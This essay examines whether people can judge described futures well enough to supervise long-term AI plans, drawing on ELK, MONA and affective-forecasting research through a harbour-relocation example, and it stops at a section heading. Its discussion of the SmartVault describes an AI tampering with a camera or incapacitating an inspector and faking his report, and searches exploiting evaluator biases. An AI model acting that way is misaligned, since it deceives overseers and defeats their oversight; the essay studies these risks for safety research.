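# Can people judge described futures well enough to supervise long-term AI plans?

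## Approving a plan from a description of where it leads

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people check what an AI system does, with the power to stop or correct it. During training, people often do this by scoring the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards outputs that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some researchers have proposed extending it from outputs to plans. The AI system works out a plan, and a person, the evaluator, reads an outcome description, which is an account of what the world would be like if somebody carried the plan out. The evaluator then approves the plan, rejects it or gives it a score. The hardest cases are long-horizon plans, whose important results arrive years after the approval.

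This kind of supervision depends on how well people judge futures they have only read about. Psychologists have studied parts of that ability for decades, though mostly not in connection with AI.

### Why judge the result and leave the actions aside

The alternative, checking the actions themselves, is difficult because a capable system can find good actions that look bad to experts, and bad ones that look good. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. But anyone who knows the rules can look at the final position and tell who won.

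AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on computers and other systems, are also hard to supervise because they take so many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes streams of tiny actions, each with little at stake, whose combined effect can be severe. Reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan will miss a wrong detail in a single command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

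*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents during execution, because reviewing outputs alone lets too many errors through. This is sensible advice for an agent that books travel or edits code. It helps less with a programme that runs for decades, where every step can go to plan and the plan can still lead to an outcome nobody wanted. Someone has to judge early on where such a plan leads.

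### Predicted outcomes and human scores

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, explains how such a system could work. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. Some of the possible action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated.

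The scheme begins with a situation *s*, which includes what the vault's camera has shown so far, and a candidate sequence of actions *a*. A trained predictor *f* takes both and produces *t*, a predicted trajectory, which in this case is the footage that the camera would go on to record:

t = f(s, a)

A person watches the predicted footage and scores it:

r = H(t)

Here *H* stands for the human judgement and *r* for the resulting score. Nobody can watch footage for every candidate, so a second model learns from a sample of human scores to predict the score that a person would give. Write Ĥ for that model. The system then searches through action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted score:

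a* = argmax Ĥ(f(s, a))

"Argmax" means the choice of *a* that makes the expression largest. The simplest version of the search tries every sequence, but a practical system would use learned shortcuts to choose which ones to try.

*H* is attractive because the evaluator's score depends only on *t*, so the evaluator never has to understand *a*. The evaluator also gives the score before anyone acts, which makes it a foresight evaluation rather than a hindsight evaluation, made after the outcome is known.

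*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tested a small version of this approach. Its method, ReQueST, generates imaginary stretches of behaviour and asks people to label them. It picks behaviour that a model of human judgement scores very high, very low or with the most uncertainty, as well as behaviour unlike anything seen so far. The high-scoring cases are meant to expose mistakes in the model before an agent exploits them. DeepMind (2019) reported that, in a simple two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST learned the boundaries of both the goal and a trap, while the methods it was compared with never learned about the trap. A dot in a trap is about as easy to judge as an outcome can be, but people could mark it as bad without an agent first falling in, which is a large part of the appeal of judging imagined outcomes.

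In the SmartVault, the predicted footage would look the same whether a plan protected the diamond, swapped it for a fake, or fed the camera a false picture. If tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for plans with good-looking footage may well find one that tampers. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same risk for AI systems in general. More sensors help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues count a human inspector who visits the vault and writes a report as another sensor, and in their worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

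Their preferred remedy, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), gives the problem its name. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show must somewhere represent that the camera has been doctored. The aim is to train it to answer truthfully when a person asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later recast the task as checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

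If this work succeeded completely, the evaluator would have a true account of what a plan leads to, but would still have to decide whether to want it. A reply in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes the intended division of labour, in which ELK brings out the information people need to understand an action's consequences, and people decide whether those consequences are good. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a later programme, in which the check on whether things look good for the right reasons has become optional. Something still has to play the part of *H* in that programme, because its required ingredients include a function that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs or to states of the world.

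Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to judge the distant future through a chain of deference, rather than having people alive today score it all at once. They write in an appendix that judging it might take concepts nobody has yet, for instance to settle whether some alien form of life matters morally. In the chain, a person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and on that basis picks the near-future version of themselves whom they would most trust with the next choice. If two possible tomorrows differ in whether the person misses a meal, they will tend to pick the one with the meal. Tomorrow's self picks a successor in turn, and so on for a long time, and the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like. The whole chain runs inside the AI's predictions, so nobody has to wait for it, but the AI must predict people tolerably well and answer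 questions about those predictions honestly. Without such an AI, someone in the present has to read about the plan's result and decide whether to approve it.

### Three judgements in one approval

In an invented case, a harbour city of 300,000 people floods more often every decade, and its council must choose between building sea walls and moving the city inland over thirty years. An AI system has worked out both plans, down to thousands of contracts, land purchases and construction schedules that no councillor could read through. It gives the council a one-page description of each result. The page about the walls describes the old quarter, the fish market and the ferry still in place behind eight metres of concrete, with pumps running day and night and a yearly levy to pay for them. The page about the move describes dry streets on a ridge, new schools, and a tram down to the salt marsh where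 the port used to be.

Nobody could watch thirty years of predicted footage of a city, so the prediction has to be turned into a page of text for the councillor, a step that was not necessary in the vault example. If *D* is that step and *t* is the predicted trajectory, the councillor's score is r = H(D(t)). Two accurate pages about the same *t* can mention different things.

A councillor voting on the move has to answer three questions with one vote. The first is whether the move will happen, or whether the money will run out in year twelve with half the city on the ridge. The second is what it would be like to live there. The third is whether the move is good, taking into account the people who would rather have stayed, the people not yet born, and whatever else a city owes to anyone. A councillor can easily favour the move on one question and oppose it on another. One may be sure that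 the move will go to schedule, expect to enjoy the new streets, and still vote against it because she thinks it wrong to break up the fishing families. Another may think the move is right but vote against it because he expects the trams to open late. The vote record doesn't distinguish between these two rejections.

The difference matters when somebody tries to improve the judgement. An engineer can check the drainage forecast, and people who have left flooded towns elsewhere can describe what the first winter was like, but neither settles how much weight the fishing families deserve.

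In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) address part of this problem for AI systems that learn people's goals from their choices. They aim to separate those goals from people's beliefs. When a person prefers one unfinished course of events to another, the preference may reflect what the person values or what they expect to happen next, and a system that confuses the two will learn the wrong goal.

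Proposals differ in how much of the work they leave to the evaluator. In the SmartVault scheme the predictor *f* handles the question of what will happen, and the evaluator has only to say whether the footage looks good. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the overseer does the forecasting too. An ordinary agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts each action in the light of all the rewards that follow it. A MONA agent learns only from the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

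r_MONA = r_I + r_A

The first part, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it must not draw on the action's observed consequences. The agent's only incentive to plan ahead therefore comes from people's foresight, so training favours only plans that people predict will be good. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems much stronger than today's and do not recommend it for current ones. They also advise designers to shrink each step only until people can evaluate it accurately. This advice works only if someone knows how large a step people can evaluate, and a thirty-year relocation may well be too large.

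The split between predicting outcomes and judging them is also less clean in practice. A councillor who doubts the tram's opening date will keep doubting it even when told that the date is for the predictor to assess, and that doubt will affect the councillor's score.

### What counts as a reliable judgement

A forecast can be wrong about how high something will be and still rank it correctly. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, illustrate this with a person who predicts a positive mood of 80 on a 100-point scale and then experiences 60. The forecast is 20 points too high in absolute terms, but if the person's usual mood is 50, it has relative accuracy because it was right that the day would be better than usual. Researchers measure absolute accuracy by the gap between forecast and experience, and relative accuracy by how closely the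 two rise and fall together.

The choice of measure can change what a whole field of research appears to show. The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data of 11 studies in which people predicted their own feelings, and concluded that people do this less badly than the literature had suggested, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*

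A supervisor who has to choose between plans mainly needs the order to be right. Suppose that life in the city would in fact merit a score of 60 behind the walls and 70 on the ridge. A councillor who scores the two pages 75 and 85 is out by 15 points each time and picks the better plan. A colleague who scores them 68 and 66 is closer on both counts and picks the worse one. In symbols, let *v* be a plan's true value and *e* the evaluator's error, so that r = v + e. Then the gap between the two scores is

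r₁ − r₂ = (v₁ − v₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

When a person compares two plans, an error that affects both equally cancels out. The person chooses the worse plan only if the errors favor it by more than the better plan's true advantage.

Absolute scores still matter in some decisions. If the council approves any plan that scores above 50, a general tendency to overrate described futures will lead it to approve bad plans. Absolute scores also matter when the council compares a plan with the present, because councillors know today's city from living in it and the future one only from a written description. An error caused by judging from a description then affects only the plan's score, so it doesn't cancel out.

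Moeck and colleagues separate two questions about how well people predict the order of their feelings. The first is whether a person feels better on the days for which they predicted better feelings. The second is whether people who predict higher levels than others also experience higher levels. Knowing that cheerful councillors will be cheerful in either city doesn't help the council decide which city to build. The council needs each evaluator to rank the options correctly, which is closer to the first question.

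The true value *v* also means something different for each of the three judgements. People can check whether the tram opened, and residents can report in thirty years what living on the ridge is like. No comparable record exists for whether the move was good, and the nearest substitute is probably the verdict evaluators would reach with full information and plenty of time to think.

### The sceptical argument

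A sceptic about this form of supervision can put the case in five premises.

1. Some supervision of AI rests on outcome descriptions. People approve certain plans chiefly on the strength of an account of the result, since they can neither follow the actions nor wait for the result to arrive.
2. People misjudge these descriptions systematically. The errors lean in particular directions, so asking more evaluators and taking the average does not remove them.
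3. The errors change which plan wins. They fall more heavily on some plans than on others, by enough to put the worse one on top. The council builds the walls because of something about the two pages, when the ridge would have been better.
4. Searching for high ratings magnifies the errors. An AI that looks through thousands of possible cities for the one that councillors will rate highest is likely to find one whose rating owes a good deal to their mistakes.
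5. No change of procedure corrects the errors enough. Better descriptions, trained evaluators, simulations and judgements made after the event all leave too much of the problem in place.

If all five premises hold, people's approval of a long-term plan after reading a description of where it leads is poor evidence that the plan is better than the alternatives. The familiar finding that people predict their feelings badly is not enough to support this conclusion, because an error common to every option does not change their ranking. The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. If the city's own engineers had drawn up the only two plans under consideration, the premise about search would barely apply, and the argument would depend on the other four.

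## Predicting how a future would feel

When a councillor reads about the tram and the salt marsh and thinks she would be happy there, she is making an affective forecast, a prediction of how she would feel in a situation she has not yet experienced. Psychologists divide such forecasts into four parts: valence (whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant), the specific emotion (such as relief or grief), intensity, and duration.

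People are mostly right about whether a future event would feel good or bad. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) remark in *Focalism* that anyone granted three wishes by a genie would know to ask for good health and not severe arthritis. People also predict specific emotions fairly well when a situation has one obvious meaning, but less well when it would cause several emotions at once. Someone moving away from a flooded street may foresee the relief but not the homesickness.

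Most of the research concerns the intensity and duration of feelings, which people tend to overestimate. Psychologists call this the impact bias. It matters to the council because both plans have good and bad sides. To choose between them, the councillors need to know more than whether dry streets are pleasant and losing a home is painful. They need to know how much each would affect people's lives, and for how long.

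The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by a wellbeing research organisation, also lists an opposite error called future anhedonia, in which people believe that pleasures and pains will be less intense in the future than they are now. Councillors judging a thirty-year plan could make both errors. They might exaggerate how much the move would affect residents' feelings and still expect those feelings to be weaker in year thirty than they would be today.

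### Bad news that fades

In six studies published in 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested people's forecasts of how they would feel after a romantic break-up, a decision about academic tenure, an election, unflattering personality feedback, a story about a child's death, and rejection for a job. In the tenure study, assistant professors predicted that the decision would affect their happiness for several years. Among people who had already been through the decision, those who had received tenure were no happier than those who had not. In the election study, voters expected to be significantly happier a month later if their candidate for state governor won than if the candidate lost. A month after the vote, both groups were as happy as they had been before it.

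*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) later put these overestimates on a common scale, Hedges's *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Five of the six studies had values between 0.46 and 1.06. The study of break-ups had a value of −0.10, which is close to no bias.

Gilbert and colleagues attributed much of the error to immune neglect. When something bad happens, people reinterpret it until it hurts less. A rejected job candidate, for example, decides that the firm was badly run. Gilbert and colleagues call this capacity the psychological immune system, and people leave it out of their forecasts because it works largely outside awareness. To test this directly, the job study told some candidates that one person had rejected them and others that a whole panel had. One person's verdict is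 easier to dismiss, and ten minutes later the candidates rejected by one person felt better than those rejected by a panel. People making forecasts expected no such difference.

People also overestimate how happy good events will make them. Immune neglect can't explain this, because people don't need to recover from good events. Wilson and Gilbert found that Democrats expected to be substantially happier in the week after Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996, but were no happier than before.

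### Football and an ordinary Monday

The second explanation is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as people's tendency to overestimate how much they will think about an event and underestimate how much other events will influence their thoughts and feelings. Someone imagining getting tenure pictures the good news but leaves out everyday problems such as an overdue chapter or a flat car battery. Focalism is closely related to the focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to a feature of a life or place because they are paying attention to it.

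Wilson and colleagues reasoned that if people forget the rest of their lives when they predict their feelings, reminding them should improve their forecasts. They recruited 88 football fans from two Virginia universities, one to two months before the universities' teams played each other. About half first filled in a "diary" of what they expected to do on a day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and studying, then wrote down what they would be doing in each of the 24 hours. Everyone predicted their general happiness after a win and after a loss. The diary made no difference to predictions for the day of the game, but it brought predictions for the next three days closer to the fans' usual level of happiness.

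A second study followed 263 fans through five weeks of a later season. By the Monday or Tuesday after a game, their happiness was not clearly related to the result. When some of them listed what they had been thinking about, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game.

Neither study compared one person's forecast with the same person's experience. A third study did, with 27 fans whose team won the game. Fans who did not fill in the diary predicted that they would be 1.43 points above their usual level the next day, on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 below it. Fans who filled it in predicted 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. On average, fans overestimated by about 1.6 points without the diary and 0.6 with it. With so few people, the direct test of whether the diary reduced the error was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .10), but a narrower comparison that the researchers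 had designed around the pattern they predicted was clearly significant.

In two further studies, people imagined national events, a space disaster in one and the end of a war in the other. In the disaster study, one version of the diary listed only emotionally neutral activities, such as cooking, and it worked as well as a version that mixed pleasant and unpleasant ones. People seemed to moderate their forecasts because they realised that daily life would distract them from the event, and they didn't need to think of anything cheerful to offset it.

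An overseer could easily use this exercise before asking for a score. It pulls forecasts towards a person's usual level, which helps when the event leaves daily life much as it was, as a football result does. But a move that adds forty minutes to everybody's commute changes what goes in the diary. An evaluator would have to fill in a day as it would go under the plan, and the outcome description may not include enough detail for that. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) also reviews earlier work in which similar exercises did little to correct predictions about living with an illness, while prompting people to think about how they would adapt worked better.

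### A misread question

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some days afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that many people misread the first question. After imagining a candidate's victory, for example, they might predict how they will feel about the victory. If so, the researchers are comparing a forecast of feelings about the event with a report of general happiness.

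Misreading the question is easily confused with focalism, in which a person understands the question but wrongly expects the event to dominate the week. Someone who misreads the question may know that it won't.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on the 2008 American presidential election, with 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions, with Obama's supporters averaging 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9. After the election, the students who reported their general happiness showed the usual bias. McCain's supporters had overestimated their misery by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters their joy by 0.48. Among students who reported their feelings about the result,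 McCain's supporters had predicted accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

In a follow-up, 99 other students reported how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% had misread it as being about the election. These students predicted about 0.7 points more happiness than those who read it correctly, so misreading could account for only some of the overestimate.

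The clearest evidence came from students awaiting an exam grade. Before asking some of them how happy they would be in general, Levine and colleagues asked how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students then got a lower grade than they expected. Among these students, those asked only the general question had overestimated the damage to their general happiness by 1.94 points, compared with 0.63 points for those also asked the other two. Clarifying the question removed about two thirds of the error.

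Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The overestimate was large, at 0.80 standard deviations, when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay. It was 0.37 when they asked about the event itself after a delay, and −0.01 when they asked about it immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, merged conditions meant to produce opposite effects, and coded some results in the wrong direction. Their corrections raised the figure of 0.37 to 0.53 and that of −0.01 to 0.50. They also suggested other explanations for the experiments. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may be the ones who take a general question to be about it, and the extra questions about the grade may have worked by widening students'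 attention.

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues defended most of their coding and checked these alternatives against their data. Students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question. Students who got the extra questions expected to think about their grade just as much as the others, so wider attention is an unlikely explanation. Even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the overestimate was still larger for general, delayed questions than for specific, immediate ones.

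Researchers disagreed about whether two minutes is long enough to count as a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran an experiment to test this. People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight after the article averaged 4.33. Those who first answered questions about its style averaged 3.41, and those who first watched two minutes of neutral video averaged 2.93. The predictions were fairly close to the immediate ratings, though somewhat high, and looked badly wrong when compared with ratings made after two minutes of distraction.

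Levine and colleagues make a good case that people can roughly predict how they will feel while thinking about an event, and that the measured bias is larger when participants misread the question. It is uncertain how much people still overestimate their feelings at those moments, because very few studies asked about them directly. Wilson and Gilbert's other finding matters more for a thirty-year plan: people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, even when the question is clear. Levine and colleagues accept this, and agree that people expect to think about events more than they do.

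A misread question makes people in a psychology experiment look worse at forecasting than they are, but in AI supervision it causes a real error, because the evaluator's score affects the decision whichever question she had in mind. A councillor asked to rate life on the ridge may instead rate how she feels about the ridge while reading about it. This error is at least easy to reduce, since two extra questions removed most of it for the exam grades.

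### Getting the order right

Studies of the impact bias mostly measure absolute accuracy. Mathieu and Gosling's 2012 meta-analysis also measured relative accuracy, by which people looked better but still not very good. Levine and colleagues, who count 16 studies in the analysis, give the average correlation between forecast and experience as 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation is easier to judge as a rate of correct comparisons. If forecasts and experiences both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, then the chance that the higher of two forecasts belongs to the person with the better experience is

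P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.28 this gives about 59%, against 50% for a coin toss. In the election study, Levine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 when they asked about the result itself, which would give 85%. But they pooled supporters of both candidates, so part of the correlation reflects an easy prediction: Obama's supporters knew they would be pleased if he won, and McCain's knew they would not.

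Forecasts can also be accurate for a group on average but poor at predicting which people will feel better or worse than others. Students with disappointing grades predicted an average happiness of 4.34 about the grade and reported 4.04, so the forecast was very good for the group. Yet across all the students who answered that question, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues partly attribute this to the wide range of outcomes that count as a lower grade than expected. Averaging many evaluators' forecasts could give a good estimate of how a group will feel, even if each person's forecast is a poor guide to how that person will feel.

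These correlations compare different people facing the same event, not one person's ranking of two futures. The research on the impact bias does suggest how such a ranking could go wrong. Let *b* be a person's usual happiness and *v* the happiness that a plan would really bring. A simple version of the bias multiplies the change by some factor *k* greater than 1:

r = b + k(v − b)

For two plans with the same *k*, the difference between the scores is

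r₁ − r₂ = k(v₁ − v₂)

Suppose the usual level is 50 and the true values are 60 behind the walls and 70 on the ridge. A factor of 1.5 turns those values into scores of 65 and 80. The better plan still scores higher, but the bias widens its lead from 10 points to 15. The wider lead matters if the council is deciding how much to pay for the better plan, and not just which plan to choose.

The order can change if people exaggerate some effects more than others. Suppose moving to the ridge brings gains worth 35 points and losses worth 15, and the walls bring gains worth 12 and losses worth 2. The true values are again 70 and 60. If councillors foresee the gains correctly but double the losses, they score the ridge at 50 + 35 − 30 = 55 and rank it below the walls, which they score at 50 + 12 − 4 = 58.

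Immune neglect gives a reason to expect something like this because it applies only to bad events, and the 1998 studies did find a stronger bias for bad events than for good ones. The election results also fit the pattern. The exam results fit it less well. Without the clarifying questions, students who did worse than expected missed by 1.94 points and those who did better missed by 1.72, though the second group had only 11 students.

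### Asking somebody who is already there

In surrogation, forecasters predict their feelings by finding out how someone else feels in the same situation, without having to imagine it themselves. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this method by asking undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his home town and favourite film. Others, according to Time magazine, saw only a number from 1 to 100, which was the enjoyment rating of a woman who had met him. The women who saw the rating made better predictions. A second experiment, in which people predicted their reaction to an evaluation by a peer, gave the same result.

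Accounts of the size of the advantage vary. Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, puts it at 30 to 60 per cent. The Dartmouth's *decision making process is often flawed prof says* (2009), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Gilbert, states that the women given the rating were twice as accurate as the others. The samples were small, with 25 people in the first experiment and 88 in the second, and judging a speed date is very different from judging a new city.

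The method works because people react to many things in much the same way, and because another person's rating reflects everything that happened, including what a description leaves out. Walsh and Ayton describe an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people would receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, apparently because they pictured the prize and did not allow for the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt made good predictions.

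Walsh and Ayton note that 75% of participants in the speed-dating study thought the profile would serve them better than the other woman's rating. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the research group later found a Korean sample similarly reluctant to rely on other people's reports, and also found that people expect friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', although the two were equally useful.

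Gilbert's experiments withheld the description of the event, but Walsh and Ayton pointed out that outside a laboratory people nearly always know something about the event as well as how others felt about it. They asked 591 people to imagine having a serious medical condition for a year and to predict their happiness on a nine-point scale. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis, another learned only that ten people with the condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, and a third got both. People who had only the number predicted the most happiness, though still less than 6.5. People who had only the description predicted the least, and people who had both fell in between. In further studies, people still discounted the reports when the number of people reporting was different or the response scale was longer.

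Nobody in the experiment contracted kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' average as the right answer. Their results show how much weight people give to such reports, and only indirectly how much the reports improve a forecast. The results still point to a serious difficulty for supervision by outcome description, because the evaluator always has a description. Adding residents' reports should help, but less than the reports alone would.

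Surrogation has other limits that matter for long-term plans. It relies on people reacting alike, so it should work less well where their reactions vary widely. It also needs fresh reports. Gilbert told Lambert that people remember past happiness poorly and that the only question about their happiness they answer well is how happy they are right now.

For many futures there is nobody to ask, and the nearest substitute may be people who already live with parts of them. No one has lived in the relocated harbour city, but people elsewhere live behind sea walls, in new districts on high ground, or in towns that have lost their fishing fleet. Their current ratings could be the starting point for forecasting how each part would feel. Forecasters would still have to imagine how the parts combine, since a new tram may mean something different to a person who has also lost the neighbours she used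 to visit.

An AI system could also write reports from imagined residents. These might read just like surrogates' reports, but they would be forecasts and could be only as good as the model that produced them. A real resident's rating is informative because the resident has had the experience, including the parts that nobody thought to predict.

A third possibility is to create some surrogates by carrying out a small part of the plan. This works for a plan that can be carried out in stages and stopped between them, but not for one that must happen all at once or whose worst effects appear only at full scale.

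### The council's forecasts

If the harbour city's councillors resemble the people in these studies, they will overestimate how much each plan will change residents' happiness. They will picture the grief of leaving the old quarter and the pleasure of the tram, but overlook everyday things like homework, dentist appointments and broken boilers, which would fill most days under either plan. This bias alone would distort the plans' scores but not necessarily change which plan wins.

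Another finding suggests that people may misjudge the two plans in different ways. The Happier Lives Institute lists the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings fade more quickly than mild ones. One explanation is that people work to get over a serious blow but put up with a minor irritation. The move would mostly bring serious blows, such as packing up a family home or watching the fish market close. The walls would bring pump noise, a blocked view and a yearly levy, which may never be bad enough for people to work to get over them. Councillors who overlook this will probably overrate how much the move would hurt in the long run compared with the walls. This is an inference from studies of other things, and nobody has tested it on a city.

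The studies also cover much less than thirty years. Most compare forecasts with feelings minutes, days or weeks later, and even the tenure study covered only some years. After thirty years, many of the people on the ridge will have been born there and will have lost nothing. The experiments above asked people about their own feelings, but a councillor is mostly predicting those of other people, some not yet born. Even when people predict their own tastes, they tend to exaggerate how closely these will resemble their present ones, which the Happier Lives Institute lists as projection bias.

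The council can still do better than read two pages and vote. Before councillors score the cities, it can ask them to write out an ordinary Tuesday in each one, hour by hour. It can ask how they feel about the plan separately from how happy residents would be on most days. It can collect current happiness ratings from towns that built walls and towns that moved, and show them to councillors before the descriptions. It can move one street to the ridge first and ask the people there every few months how happy they are now. If the fishing families on that street give very different answers from the office workers, the average rating will be a poor guide for either group.

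## Giving too much weight to what the description mentions

A councillor can write out every hour of a Tuesday on the ridge and still misjudge the city. She may know that residents will have jobs and friends, yet base her score on the tram because the description she is reading is about the tram. This error is called the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) tested it on American students in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*

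Focalism, by contrast, is a mistake about what will occupy someone's mind after an event. The two errors often occur together, and some writers don't separate them. The Happier Lives Institute, for example, discusses the California study under focalism. The difference matters for correcting the errors, because a list of competing events may help a forecaster who has overlooked them, but a forecaster with the full list can still give those events the wrong weight.

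### Sunshine and satisfaction

David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman wanted to know how well people can predict a changed climate's effect on the wellbeing of future generations. Nobody could check such predictions, so they used two existing climates. They surveyed 1,993 students at four universities, two in the Midwest (Michigan and Ohio State) and two in Southern California (UCLA and UC Irvine).

Some students rated their own satisfaction with life overall, from −5 to +5, and then with 11 aspects of it, such as job prospects, social life and winter weather. Others predicted the ratings of a student with their own values and interests at one of the other universities. Everyone also rated how important each aspect was to the wellbeing of the person whose life they were rating.

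The table gives the Californian rating minus the Midwestern one, adjusted for differences such as ethnicity between the samples.

| | Students' ratings of their own lives | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

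Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be happier. They were right that Californians liked their weather much more, but wrong to expect the weather to make a noticeable difference to satisfaction with life as a whole.

The students also rated other people's lives lower than their own, averaging 1.99 against 2.79. That error applied to both regions, so it would not affect a choice between them, but the advantage of about 0.6 that they wrongly attributed to Californians would.

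Schkade and Kahneman used a mediation analysis to investigate why students predicted that Californians would be happier. The region of the imagined student predicted the overall rating, so they added ratings for one aspect of life at a time to the statistical model to see whether region still made a difference. Its effect almost disappeared when they added winter weather or cultural opportunities, but remained when they added job prospects or finances. This fits the idea that students expected Californians to be happier because of the climate and the culture. It doesn't prove it, because, as Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge, students who already believed that Californians were happier might have rated everything about California more generously.

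The importance ratings are more direct evidence about weights. Students rated climate as slightly more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale), and they did not rate the other aspects as less important in return. Some of the predicted advantage also came from mistakes about the features themselves. Students expected a large gap in cultural opportunities, but residents reported almost no gap, and students got the direction of the safety gap wrong.

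Mentioning a feature does not always increase its weight. Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on wellbeing, and this made no difference to the importance ratings. But a more direct prompt can have a large effect. They cite a study that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

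The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the American electricity industry, funded the California study. Schkade and Kahneman suspected that people would exaggerate how much global warming would reduce happiness. Their results support this suspicion for changes like the difference between Michigan's weather and California's. They are much weaker evidence about floods or failed harvests, which would affect safety and income, two of the aspects that students rated most important.

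### Two honest pages, two winners

A simple model treats overall satisfaction *S* as a weighted sum, in which *x* is how good each feature of a place is and *w* is how much the feature counts:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the ridge stands above the sea fog, so that residents there would rate their climate 4 points higher than residents behind the walls. If climate's true weight in satisfaction is 0.05, the better climate makes the ridge's residents 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points more satisfied. If reading about the fog leads a councillor to give climate a weight of 0.30, she will predict a difference of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points, which is six times the true effect even though she is right about the weather.

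Now suppose that the walls would keep old neighbours together, so that residents there would rate their social life 1 point higher, and that social life has a weight of 0.40. If nothing else differs, the ridge's true lead is

0.05 × 4 − 0.40 × 1 = −0.2

and the walls are the better plan. After a page about clear skies, the councillor's estimate is

0.30 × 4 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.8

and the ridge wins. The order changes as soon as the weight on climate passes 0.10. These numbers are invented, and the jump in weight is much larger than the shift in the students' importance ratings, but a modest jump is enough when two plans are close.

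A writer who preferred the walls could leave out the fog and describe the neighbours. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct on either page. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a one-page account of a city has to leave out nearly everything. Schkade and Kahneman mention a deliberate version, in which a politician announces small initiatives with great fanfare so that voters overestimate their effect.

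Some things are also easier to describe than others. A description of a future city can easily give the height of the walls and the frequency of the trams, but it is harder to convey whether people there will feel useful, so a writer may well leave that out. In a study reported by the Happier Lives Institute, charity donors estimated how much homeless people valued different needs on a ten-point scale. They put physical needs such as food at 8.84 and psychological needs such as meaning and purpose at 6.81, while homeless people themselves rated both at about 8.5.

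Schkade and Kahneman note that focusing does less harm when people focus on things that are important. The council could therefore fix a list of topics before anyone writes the pages, based on what seems to matter most to people in comparable towns. Both pages would then cover every topic at similar length, including topics on which the plans barely differ. Councillors might still weigh the topics wrongly, but the writer would have less influence over how they weigh them.

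### An accurate account of dialysis

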